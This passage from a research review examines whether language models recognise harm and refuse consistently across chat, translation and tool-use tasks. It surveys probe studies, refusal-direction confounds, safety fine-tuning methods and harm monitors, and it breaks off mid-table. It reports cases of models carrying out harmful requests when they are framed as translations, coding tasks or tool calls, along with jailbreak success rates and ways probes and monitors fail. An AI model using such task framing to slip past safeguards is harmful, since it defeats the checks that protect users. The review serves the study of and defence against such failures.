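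Two further experiments, in which six of the models translated hate texts and people judged the results, test recognition more directly. When the prompt told the models to check the text for violations first, harmful translations by GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 100% to about 28%, and the rates for the other models with reported figures fell below 5%. Chu and colleagues infer that the models can recognise harmful text but don't always do so during a task, which makes them "unwitting accomplices". But the instruction also implies that violations matter, so it could have lowered the refusal threshold without improving recognition.

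The other experiment mixed harmful passages with harmless ones, keeping the task (translation) and the total length the same. GPT-4 Turbo produced harmful translations 32 percentage points more often when a tenth of the text was harmful than when all of it was. The difference was 49 points for Gemma and 29 to 34 points for the two Llama models. Since the task didn't change, a task-specific threshold can't explain these differences. A more natural explanation is that diluting the harmful text weakens the harm signal, though only measurements inside the models could confirm this.

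Training data may be part of the cause. Chu and colleagues read 500 examples from a large public safety-training dataset and found none that resembled translating harmful text.

### Changing the instructions around a request

If judging by the task and judging by the output are both defensible, developers may want to choose between them for each product, most obviously in the system prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth's system-prompt study gives some idea of how well this would work. It separates a model's discriminability ($d'$) from its criterion ($c$, which is higher when the model refuses less readily).

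The researchers wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, such as answering, refusing, asking for clarification and transforming supplied text. Each family had prompts at three levels of clarity: vague, explicit, and explicit with a rule for uncertain cases. The ten open models received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt. After excluding variation explained by other factors, the choice of family accounted for 28.6% of the remaining variation in the criterion but only 8.0% in discriminability. Clarity accounted for 18.8% and 1.4%, respectively.

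More specific prompts made the models refuse more readily, with the average criterion falling from 0.506 to 0.435 and then to 0.363. Discriminability, which measures how well the models tell safe requests from unsafe ones, barely changed, at 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41.

One of the refusing prompts tells the model to go ahead if the user only wants to translate, summarise or classify harmful content "without enabling it". One of the transforming prompts tells the model to refuse the unsafe part, or give a safer high-level version, if the transformation itself would enable harm. However, the requests came from two standard safety tests, HarmBench and XSTest, and the study doesn't report separate results for harmful text in translation tasks. It shows that instructions can move the criterion, but not that they can make a model adopt either position on translation.

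$d'$ treats every response other than a refusal the same way, so a model that answers a dangerous request with a clarifying question gets the same score as one that complies. About a third of all responses in the study asked for clarification. Gupta and Tanwisuth also caution that $d'$ measures how well refusals separate the two kinds of request, not how well the model recognises harm internally.

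Both quantities depend on which requests the researcher labels unsafe. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 direct harmful requests, 30 of 100 requests to translate harmful text and 2 of 100 harmless requests. The table shows how these 300 responses look under the two labels.

| Harmful translations count as | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, judging by the task | 90% | 16% | 2.28 | −0.14 |
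| Unsafe, judging by the output | 60% | 2% | 2.31 | 0.90 |

Discriminability is almost the same, but the criterion shifts from a slight bias toward refusal to a considerable bias against it. One researcher would recommend training the model to refuse less, and the other to refuse more.

### What OpenAI's policy permits

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. In the February 2025 edition, what a model may do with text supplied by a user depends mostly on the task. According to commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, models must not produce sexual content involving minors, even by transforming text that the user provides. They may transform restricted content, such as dangerous information and sensitive personal data, if the user provides it. A model could therefore translate dangerous instructions that it should not write itself.

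OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, its announcement of that edition, that the rules should cover every reason it wants its models to refuse. By that standard, refusing to translate a text is a mistake unless a written rule supports the refusal. OpenAI still described the Model Spec as its formal framework for model behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), but it has revised the document substantially since 2024, so the details of the rule on transformations may have changed.

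This policy complicates the results for GPT-5.2. Chu and colleagues took their categories of harm from OpenAI's moderation classifier, which labels content, whereas the Model Spec describes what a model should do with it. GPT-5.2 could follow the Model Spec by translating a violent text, and the classifier could still flag the translation. Chu and colleagues count that response as a failure of alignment, though it may be what OpenAI intended.

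### What an ideal model would share across tasks

The two positions can be written as one rule. Let $h$ be the harm that a text could do, $a$ the share of that harm that completing the task would pass on or carry out, and $v$ the value of the task to legitimate users. The model should refuse when

$$a\,h > v, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad h > \frac{v}{a}.$$

The examples from the two datasets suggest that $a$ should depend on both the task and the text. Translating a question about chlorine gas passes on almost no harmful information, while translating a working method passes on a good deal to readers who couldn't understand the original. Judging a request by its task means setting $a$ close to zero for every translation or summary, and judging it by the output means setting $a$ close to one whenever the harmful text reappears.

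An ideal model would share its recognition of harm, $h$, across tasks, including those where it should comply. Suppose a user asks for a translation of a dangerous recipe with a step missing, then asks the model to fill in the step. If the model hadn't recognised the danger while translating, it would have to do so at the second request, which might contain very little about the subject.

In the same model, the refusal threshold, $v/a$, would vary with the task. If $v$ is 1 throughout, the threshold is 1 for a direct answer ($a=1$) and 4 for a translation that passes on a quarter of the harm ($a=1/4$). An agent that carries out the harmful act should have a lower threshold than a chat model that only describes it, for example 0.5 if acting does twice the harm ($a=2$). Rodríguez and colleagues found the opposite order in all eight of their models.

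## Whether the measurements track harm or the wording of the prompt

Comparing refusal thresholds between tasks makes sense only if the harm reading measures harm. Researchers often take harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, so the prompts may also differ in length, grammar or task. A direction or probe built from these prompts can reflect any of those differences.

### What an unbalanced dataset does

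In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the harm direction is $(2,0)$ in both chat and translation, and translation raises every prompt's second coordinate by 3. Suppose a researcher takes three quarters of the harmful prompts from chat and three quarters of the harmless ones from translation. The pooled averages are

$$\mu_{\text{harmful}} = \tfrac34(2,0)+\tfrac14(2,3) = (2,\,0.75), \qquad \mu_{\text{harmless}} = \tfrac14(0,0)+\tfrac34(0,3) = (0,\,2.25).$$

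Their difference is $(2,-1.5)$, which has a cosine of 0.8 with the true harm direction. The vertical part is purely the difference between the two tasks. Projecting the four groups onto the unit vector $(0.8,-0.6)$ gives these readings:

| Task | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0 | 1.6 |
| Translation | −1.8 | −0.2 |

Harm moves the activations equally far in translation and chat, even though harmful translation prompts score lower than harmless chat prompts. The lower scores therefore don't show that the harm signal is weaker in translation.

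The usual score wouldn't reveal the problem, because the direction has an AUROC of 0.94 on new data with the same imbalance. The AUROC falls to 0.75 if all four groups are equally common, and to 0.44 if most harmful prompts come from translation and most harmless ones from chat. Even if the model represented nothing about harm, the pooled difference would be $(0,-1.5)$ and would have an AUROC of 0.75 on data with the original imbalance.

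Computing the difference within each task and then averaging the two differences recovers $(2,0)$. Rodríguez et al. and Gupta et al. both compute harm directions within a single setting, which avoids this error.

Refusal directions are harder to balance, because the groups being compared depend on which prompts the model refuses. In the study by Rodríguez and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful requests far more often in chat than with tools. If they had pooled the two settings instead of treating each separately, chat prompts would have made up 91% of the refused group and 6% of the answered group. The resulting "refusal direction" would mostly have separated chat from tool use.

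### Probes that learn where a prompt came from

Maskey and colleagues trained a probe to tell over-refusals from harmful-refusals, but it probably learned surface differences between the prompts. It was highly accurate from the first layer, before the model had done much computation, and they suggest that it may have relied on such differences because the two groups came from different datasets and used different words. The probe may also have used the task to tell the groups apart. Another of their probes identified the task with 80% accuracy at the first layer, and by their per-task counts, 38 of 104 harmful-refusals came from tasks with no recorded over-refusals.

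In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models to separate Alpaca's everyday instructions from one collection of harmful prompts. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from the same sources, but only 0% to 43% accurate on harmful prompts from two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench.

An accuracy near zero means that the probe classified almost every harmful prompt as harmless, which is much worse than guessing. Grammar is a likely reason. The lowest scores came from probes trained on a collection of forbidden questions, whereas Alpaca and AdvBench consist largely of instructions. A probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would make this mistake.

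Two further experiments support the suspicion. In one, a classifier that only counts words and short phrases was 84–100% accurate on the original data. In the other, GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each prompt, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o also reworded the harmless versions of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, the probes correctly classified 83–100% of them as harmless.

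This is good evidence that the probes relied on wording, but weaker evidence about what the models represent. The training data contained no harmless prompts in the style of the malicious ones, so training did not penalize the probes for relying on style. Wang and colleagues also found that the models were at least 96.5% accurate when asked whether a prompt was harmful, and they infer that the models understand harm but the probes fail to use that understanding. However, they asked about the original prompts, which are fairly easy to sort by vocabulary, so asking about the bread version would have been more convincing.

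### Harmless prompts that look harmful

A better test uses *hard negatives*, harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) compares an easy dataset, with harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, to a hard one drawn from XSTest, which includes harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process. (The paper's description of XSTest is muddled, but its 200 "harmful" prompts appear to be the unsafe ones.) Prompt length alone separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.688 on the easy data and 0.534 on the hard data, where 0.5 is chance.

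They trained probes on English prompts and tested them on translations into nine languages. The table gives AUROC for some of the languages in Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B.

| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
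| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

The English scores show that a probe can separate harmful from harmless prompts even when prompt length barely helps to tell them apart. The probe could still have relied on vocabulary, because it was trained on other XSTest prompts and may have learned which words are typical of the unsafe ones.

The results for Telugu, Swahili and Amharic matter more for comparisons between tasks. Earlier work with easy negatives found near-perfect transfer to such languages and concluded that the models still recognised harm but needed a different refusal threshold. The results with hard negatives suggest that the models also recognise harm less well in these languages. A study of chat and translation could likewise wrongly report shared recognition and a raised threshold if its harmless prompts were too easy to distinguish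 from harmful ones.

Poor machine translation may explain some of the drop. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and found that the Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese versions matched the original text about equally well, yet AUROC in Qwen fell by 0.208 in Telugu and by only 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. However, their check compares strings of characters, so it could miss the loss of a double meaning, such as the one in the question about killing a Python process.

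The best layer for the English probe also moved from layer 13 on easy data to layer 23 on hard data in Qwen, and from 3 to 20 in Aya. This fits the idea that surface cues are available early and that recognising harm takes more computation. The exact layers for the easy data mean little, because many layers probably score close to 1 on that data.

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) went further and matched each harmful request with a legitimate one on the same topic and in a similar form. The two requests differ much as deploying malware differs from analysing it during an authorised investigation. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed each one. The table gives AUROC for classifiers trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, then for classifiers trained on the matched pairs. The last column covers three of the five models.

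| What the classifier reads | Broad test data | 70 matched pairs | Matched pairs, after training on such pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 | 0.980–0.995 |
| Words or characters | 0.976–0.987 | 0.535–0.567 | 0.954–0.955 |

On the broad data, the activations predicted harmfulness only slightly better than the prompt's words did, so a high score there is little evidence that the activations track harm rather than wording. On the matched pairs, the accuracy of the word classifiers fell almost to chance, but that of the activations did not. The harmful request also scored higher along the direction in 83–93% of pairs. A direction derived from ordinary data therefore seems to contain some information about harm beyond vocabulary.

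The last column doesn't rule out an effect of wording. A word classifier trained on matched pairs also did well on new ones, so the pairs must still contain wording that gives away the label. An automated judge agreed that the two requests had the same topic in 93% of pairs, but the same form in only 72%. A word-only baseline is therefore still needed when prompts are matched by hand.

Schwarz also found that a direction adjusted for the data's covariance scored 0.945–0.974 on the pairs, though it was not trained on them. This adjustment would help in the unbalanced example because it would give little weight to the task coordinate, which varies widely among both harmful and harmless prompts. But the experiment also changed the training data, the prompt template and the way of combining tokens, so the adjustment may explain only part of the result.

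Another safeguard is to leave a whole dataset out of training. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, did this for nine datasets that contain malicious prompts. They ranked each one against the same pool of harmless prompts, so a badly placed threshold couldn't affect the score. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC on HarmBench was about 0.81, which suggests that some of the collapse in Wang and colleagues came from narrow training data and a fixed threshold. (False alarms at fixed thresholds are a separate problem for deployed monitors.)

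Adding an instruction to classify the prompt raised the HarmBench score to about 0.91. In Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well on average as "malicious" and "benign". A classification task can therefore make malicious prompts easier to detect without mentioning harm, and any comparison between classification and chat has to account for this effect. David and Fomin don't claim that their probes detect harm itself. Leaving out one dataset can't remove a cue that all the datasets share, such as malicious prompts being phrased as orders more often.

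### Wording as a cause of refusal

Wording can distort a measurement of harm, but it can also be part of what makes a model refuse. An informal forum post analyzing nine models argues that the refusal direction tracks grammar rather than danger. The analysis used 20 sets of four sentences. In one set, two sentences request a tutorial, one on making a bomb and one on making a candle, and the other two describe bombs and candles. Grammar had a partial $\eta^2$ (its share of the variance after setting aside the other factors) of 0.64, compared with 0.08 for content.

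The design can't support such a strong conclusion. The direction came from pairs of reply openings such as "I can't" and "Of course", not from prompts that a model had refused or answered. The statement that bombs are explosive devices asks for nothing, so a model has no reason to refuse it and a low reading would be correct. A second direction, meant to isolate content, was the first principal component of the differences between harmful and neutral requests. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first. Here, that would remove the average difference between harmful and neutral requests, which is what a harm direction measures. The analysis is a single study with no interventions, so it isn't much evidence about what causes refusal, but it is a reason to control for grammar.

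Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, tested the role of grammar much more thoroughly. They took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on related topics, all phrased as orders, and rewrote each in seven other forms, including conditionals and passive questions. They gave 16 models ten attempts at each harmful request. The share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer was 15 to 71 percentage points higher in the worst form than for orders. A harm probe trained only on orders was about 70% accurate in every form, so the form of a request affected refusal far more than it affected the probe's accuracy.

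The causal evidence is stronger than the modest 70% accuracy. In Gemma 2 2B, the team found a sparse autoencoder latent at layer 5 that responds to imperative verbs. Amplifying it made the model refuse every harmful request in the other forms that it had previously answered, while amplifying random latents did so for only 18%. Amplifying the imperative latent also caused refusals for about half of the harmless requests on related topics. Suppressing it on harmful orders ended just 23% of refusals. In this model, both harm and grammatical form seem to contribute to refusal. The effect of form may come from the training data, since orders made up 59–87% of the prompts in the post-training datasets that the team examined.

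A refusal direction that partly reflects a prompt's grammar may be accurate, because grammar partly determines whether the model refuses, but it would be a poor measure of harm. Task frames make harm and grammar hard to separate. A translation prompt, for example, typically puts the harmful sentence in quotation marks after a harmless instruction.

Vocabulary seems to matter less in at least some models. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) varied harm and trigger words independently and found that refusal followed harm more than vocabulary. It also traced an apparently low cosine similarity between harm and refusal to unbalanced data.

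### Early differences and late refusals

A probe may be able to tell two kinds of prompt apart at the first layer before the model has begun to treat them differently for refusal. *Question, Then Affirm* tested this in Qwen3.5 27B by presenting the same harmful claim as a statement, as a question, and as a question followed by "Yes". A simple classifier could tell the three forms apart at all 64 layers, with at most one error in 324 prompts. The AUROC for predicting refusal first passed 0.95 only at layer 31, and it reached 0.996–0.998 in layers 50–55.

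Patching gave a similar result. The team took 13 cases in which the model refused the statement but not the affirmed question, and copied activations at the last two prompt positions from the statement into the question. Up to layer 24, this closed at most 3% of the gap in the model's scores for its first word. It closed 40% at layer 37 and 87% at layer 51. The test may exaggerate how late the effect appears, because in early layers the relevant information may still be at tokens the team didn't copy. Even so, being able to separate prompts in early layers isn't enough to show that the difference between them affects refusal.

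In later layers, the form of the claim did affect refusal. Restoring only the part of the activations that lay along the difference between statement and question brought back refusal in 11 of the 13 cases. Restoring the rest, or random directions, did not bring it back in any case.

The imbalance described above probably affects one of the paper's geometric results. Turning a statement into a question moved activations against the refusal direction, with a cosine of about −0.6. But the team had built that direction from statements and questions together, and in the main data the model refused 30% of statements and 8% of questions. At those rates, statements would make up 78% of the refused prompts and 43% of the answered ones, so the refusal direction would partly encode the difference between statements and questions, whatever its connection to refusal. The patching results don't have this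 problem.

### A clean test across tasks

A clean test would start with matched pairs of harmful and harmless texts and put every text into every task. With 100 pairs and five tasks, that makes 1,000 prompts, and each of the ten combinations of task and harmfulness has 100. Harm and task are then unrelated by design. To check whether harm moves the activations in the same way in chat and translation, one can subtract one task's difference from the other's:

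$$\Delta = \big(\mu_{\text{harmful, translation}} - \mu_{\text{harmless, translation}}\big) - \big(\mu_{\text{harmful, chat}} - \mu_{\text{harmless, chat}}\big).$$

In the original two-dimensional example, $\Delta$ is $(2,0)-(2,0)=(0,0)$. If harm moved translation prompts by only 0.5, $\Delta$ would be $(-1.5,0)$. Differences between halves of one task's data show how large $\Delta$ could be from noise alone.

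Using the same texts in every task creates a new problem, however, because a classifier that has learned the word "bomb" in chat will also recognise it in translation. Word counts alone could therefore transfer perfectly. To avoid this, researchers should train the classifier on four tasks, test it on unseen texts in the fifth, and repeat this until each task has been left out once. Classifiers that use only length or words should be tested the same way, and the main classifier provides evidence of shared harm recognition only if it outperforms them.

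Because experimenters can't assign refusal, they should compare refused and answered prompts from the same task and at the same level of harm, and weight each task equally in any pooled direction. Each task therefore needs texts that the model refuses only some of the time.

The causal part would be to ablate the refusal direction found in chat while the model is translating, and compare the effect with ablating the direction found in translation and a random one. If the chat and translation directions work about equally well, the tasks probably share a mechanism. If only the translation direction works, the tasks may have separate mechanisms or different mixtures of the same features, and patching within each task would help to tell which.

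Existing studies meet different parts of this design.

| Study | What changes while the content stays the same | Tested on new | Control for wording | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodríguez and colleagues | Chat or tools | Requests, and the other setting | Three phrasings of each instruction | Neurons, judged by the harm reading |
| Maskey and colleagues | Up to 12 tasks, unevenly | Prompts | None | Single heads, with few effects |
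| Klerings and colleagues | Eight grammatical forms | Prompts and forms | Wording is what they vary | One latent, judged by refusal |
| *Question, Then Affirm* | Three forms of a claim | Claims | Wording is what it varies | Patching in a few selected cases |
| Schwarz | Nothing, but pairs share a topic | Datasets | Word and character classifiers | None |
| Balani and Panda | Language | Languages | Prompt length | None |
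| David and Fomin | Text added after the prompt | Datasets | Neutral added text | None |

Rodríguez and colleagues come closest, but they compare only two settings, and their neuron experiment doesn't measure refusal. Gupta and colleagues fill part of this gap by measuring how patching changes unsafe calls. In all five of their models, a lower reading along the chat direction also predicted an unsafe call, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. Neither study includes translation or classification, the tasks for which refusal was claimed to be task-bound.

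Putting pairs like Schwarz's into task frames like those of Maskey and colleagues would supply most of the data. Schwarz withheld the requests for safety reasons, so another team would probably have to write its own. That team would also need many more refusals per task than Maskey and colleagues, whose main data include only three refusals of harmful requests each for ciphers and document questions, too few to estimate a direction.

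## What the answer implies for safety training and for monitoring

No published study fully follows that design, so developers have to choose training data and monitors without knowing which view is right. The choice matters because, in the worst case Gupta and colleagues measured, 66% of the requests a model refused in chat still led to an unsafe tool call.

### What each view recommends

If one mechanism produces every refusal, developers can train on just a few tasks, because strengthening refusal in chat also strengthens it elsewhere. If recognition of harmful requests is shared across tasks but refusal is a separate decision, developers have to train the link from recognition to refusal in each task frame. If refusal is specific to each task, developers need training data for every task.

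The refusal curve from the comparison of chat and tool use shows how much these predictions differ. In that example, the model refused 88% of harmful requests in chat and 12% with tools. Suppose training on chat requests lowers the chat threshold from 1 to 0.

| View | Why the model rarely refused with tools | Refusal in chat after training | Refusal with tools after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mechanism | Harm reading of 0, same threshold as chat | 98% | 50% |
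| Separate decision | Harm reading of 2, threshold of 3 | 98% | 12% |
| Task-bound | A mechanism of its own | 98% | 12% |

Even if tasks share a refusal mechanism, lowering the threshold everywhere would raise the refusal rate for harmless chat requests with a reading of 0 from 12% to 50%. Strengthening the harm signal in tool prompts would be better.

The last two views differ in how much tool-use training data a developer needs. If the model recognises harm in the same way everywhere, training it to refuse fraud requests that involve tools should also teach it to refuse weapons requests that involve tools, because both produce the same signal. The task-bound view gives less reason to expect this. A developer could check by training the model on tool-use requests about a few topics and testing it on tool-use requests about others.

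### Refusals trained in text and tested on tool calls

Nawal and colleagues ran the most direct test of transfer between tasks. They fine-tuned each of seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. The training data contained no tool calls. They then gave the models 296 other harmful requests along with a web-retrieval tool.

Harmful calls fell in three models, which still used the tool for 95–99% of benign requests. The last column shows a separate experiment on the untrained models. The team steered them along a refusal direction taken from ordinary text and subtracted the effect of steering along a random direction.

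| Model | Harmful requests leading to a call before training | Change after text training | Change from steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% | −19.6 points | −5.8 points |
| Hermes 3 8B | 84.5% | −54.8 points | −33.3 points |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 89.9% | −61.5 points | −71.4 points |

Text training can therefore change tool use, which counts against a strict version of the task-bound view. But about 28–51% of the harmful requests still led to a tool call. More training data might have prevented these calls, since the training used only 80 harmful examples.

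Training helped most in the models where the text-refusal direction had the most control over tool calls, as we would expect if the two tasks share a mechanism to different degrees in different models. The evidence is thin, because three models would fall in the same order on both measures by chance one time in six, and the team chose the steering strength separately for each model. Still, Hermes 3 and Llama 3.1 8B come from the same base model, so the large difference between them probably arose in post-training.

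The other four models gave no clean result. Llama 3.2 3B made fewer harmful tool calls but also fewer benign ones, Qwen2.5 7B repeated tool-call tokens, and Granite 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B stopped calling the tool for benign requests. Nawal and colleagues used one training recipe and one random seed, and they describe the experiment as a pilot.

A test of refusal training should also count harmful answers that a model gives without calling the tool. Before any training, these answers added 11.2 percentage points to the average rate of harmful replies.

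In another experiment, they rewrote 147 harmful requests to neutralise either the topic or the requested operation. Neutralising the operation changed the rate of calls by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the topic. When they kept the topic but gave the user a protective or educational goal, six of the seven models made the call at least 99.7% of the time. These results suggest that training examples should preserve the distinction between topic and goal by pairing harmful and harmless goals on the same topic. Otherwise, the model may learn to avoid the topic altogether.

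### Training harm and refusal to move together

If refusal is a separate decision, developers could try to train its link to recognition directly. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, fine-tuned models with this aim. They took a harm direction from the last token of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. For each training prompt, they measured the cosine of the activations with these directions, $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$, and added a penalty:

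$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$
$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}}).$$

The penalty is zero on harmful prompts only when both readings reach the margin $m$, and on harmless prompts when neither reading is above zero. The team applied a similar penalty to the first 32 tokens of the reply, using directions taken from replies. They also trained the models to write refusals and to keep their answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

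The table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts. Attack success is the average over four sets of jailbreaks.

| Model and training | Successful attacks | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Average score on five ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 67.0% |
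| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 71.7% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the models refuse more of everything. HARC reduced both kinds of error, which a lower refusal threshold alone could not do.

However, this is weaker evidence for the separate-decision view than the method's purpose suggests. The penalty has two separate parts, so a model can satisfy it by raising both readings on harmful prompts without making refusal depend on recognizing harm. The harm and refusal directions did become more similar in the trained layers, but raising both readings together could also cause that. A causal test would add the harm direction to both the original and the fine-tuned model and check whether it causes more refusals in the fine-tuned one. The ordinary fine-tuning baseline also lacks the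 term that protects harmless answers, so that term may account for some of the drop in over-refusal.

One of the four jailbreak sets presents harmful requests as coding tasks, which makes it the closest of the four to a change of task. HARC reduced the attack success rate on this set only from 35% to 29% in Llama and from 42% to 34% in Qwen, while the rates on the other three sets fell to 14% or less. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the rates on the coding set to 46% and 51%. Chua and colleagues attribute HARC's small improvement to a weak harm signal on these prompts, because the method strengthens recognition that already exists. HARC worked better in Llama 3.1 70B, where the rate fell from 69% to 24%.

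These results suggest measuring the harm signal in a new task before choosing a remedy. If the signal is strong and the model still complies, the link between the signal and refusal needs training. If the signal is weak, the model first needs examples that teach it to recognise harm in that task. Further fine-tuning can undo either remedy in an open model, as fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples undid HARC.

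### How the training method changes the mechanism

The training method may matter as much as the tasks in the data. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained each of three base models in three ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate good replies. The second was supervised fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether the request is safe. The third was ORPO, a preference method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

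Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful StrongREJECT requests that succeeded, then the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused. The StrongREJECT test includes jailbreaks.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 / 6.0 | 72.1 / 0.4 | 33.3 / 17.2 |
| Supervised | 34.3 / 59.6 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.4 / 62.4 |
| Supervised with reasoning | 6.7 / 42.8 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 4.3 / 24.0 |
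| ORPO | 1.2 / 34.4 | 0.0 / 31.6 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

Adding reasoning to supervised training lowered both error rates in every model, so the models became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The gain was much smaller on a larger set of jailbreaks, where attack success fell by 2.5 points in Llama and 5.6 in Gemma but rose slightly in Qwen. ORPO did best on that set.

The training methods also produced different internal mechanisms. In all three models, the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts after supervised training was more similar to the one after ORPO than either was to the one after training with reasoning. Patching also identified different influential components. In Llama, the most influential component after supervised training was an attention head that worked against refusal, while after training with reasoning it was an MLP layer that promoted refusal.

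Whether refusal is uniform across tasks may therefore depend on how a developer trained the model, and a result for one version of Llama may not hold for the next. Nguyen and colleagues didn't vary the task, so their results don't show which method gives the most uniform refusal. Reasoning about why a request is harmful seems the most likely to carry over across tasks, because it doesn't depend on the form of the reply, but this is a guess.

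The comparison with ORPO is less controlled than the paper suggests. The supervised runs used 16,000 everyday prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset, so the data may explain some of the differences.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that no method met all three of their goals: refusal spread over many components, steering that leaves general ability intact, and faults that small edits can correct. Steering a single attention head had little effect on attack success in Gemma after supervised training, and it made Llama repeat itself. These results make it less likely that editing a few heads could correct over-refusal in one task.

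### Monitoring harm instead of refusal

A monitor can catch some of what training misses by blocking a request, or sending it for further checks, when a probe's reading is high. The three views differ on what the probe should detect.

In the earlier translation example, harmful texts that the model refused to translate averaged 4 on the harm coordinate and 3 on the refusal coordinate, while those it translated averaged 4 and 0. A monitor of the refusal signal would average 0 on the harmful requests that got through, and it would mostly flag requests that the model was going to refuse anyway. A monitor of the harm signal would average 4 on both groups. It would lose this advantage if the shared-mechanism view is right and the model translates harmful texts because the harm signal is weak.

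*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes Latent Guard, a harm monitor that flags a request if the model's activation at the last instruction token is closer to its activations for harmful requests it refused than to those for harmless requests it answered. On requests that had persuaded Qwen2 to comply, Latent Guard was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. Latent Guard also kept working after the model was fine-tuned to accept harmful requests, when a refusal monitor would have had little to detect.

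Monitoring both signals would be more useful than monitoring either alone. A high harm reading with a low refusal reading identifies a harmful request that the model is about to carry out, and the opposite combination suggests an over-refusal.

Harm monitoring is harder on other tasks. In a translation prompt, the token that Latent Guard reads may belong to the harmless instruction to translate rather than to the harmful text. Even a perfectly accurate harm monitor will flag a moderator's request to classify a threat. Whether to intervene also depends on how much of the harm would carry over into the model's output, so a monitor for mixed tasks must take the task into account.

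### Moving a probe to a new model or dataset

Developers replace their models often, and retraining every monitor takes time. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained harm probes on four base models with the 450 prompts of XSTest. He then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1.

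The harm direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

A rotation of this size does little damage because the cosine falls slowly at first. Suppose the probe's scores for safe and unsafe prompts follow two normal distributions with the same spread, whose averages lie $d'$ spreads apart. Then

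$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution. A probe trained directly on the Llama reasoning model had an AUROC of 0.930, which corresponds to a $d'$ of about 2.09. Rotating the probe by 35 degrees should multiply $d'$ by $\cos 35° \approx 0.82$, leaving 1.71 and an AUROC of 0.89. The transferred probe did slightly better, at 0.897. Between chat and tool use the harm direction can turn much further, by up to 77 degrees in the data from Rodríguez and colleagues, and even then it still separated harmful from harmless requests fairly well.

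Alarms depend on a threshold, however, and the thresholds did not transfer between datasets. Tsatsos set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. At those thresholds, the probes caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because they gave those prompts lower scores.

At their default threshold, the probes caught 59–81% of the toxic prompts and flagged at most 3% of everyday instructions. But they flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and this false-positive rate rose to 38–68% on the reasoning models, although AUROC barely changed. The probes' advantage over a text-only classifier also shrank on OR-Bench, so they are probably detecting, in part, alarming language.

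The same problem probably arises between tasks. The probe gives most harmful requests lower harm readings with tools than in chat, so a threshold chosen in chat would miss more of them with tools, even if the probe ranked every harmful tool request above every harmless one.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Even if a monitor's false alarm rate looks small in a test, false alarms can overwhelm it in use. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful and 20,000 are harmless but sound harmful. The rates below are close to those Tsatsos measured.

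| Kind of request | Number | Share flagged | Alarms |
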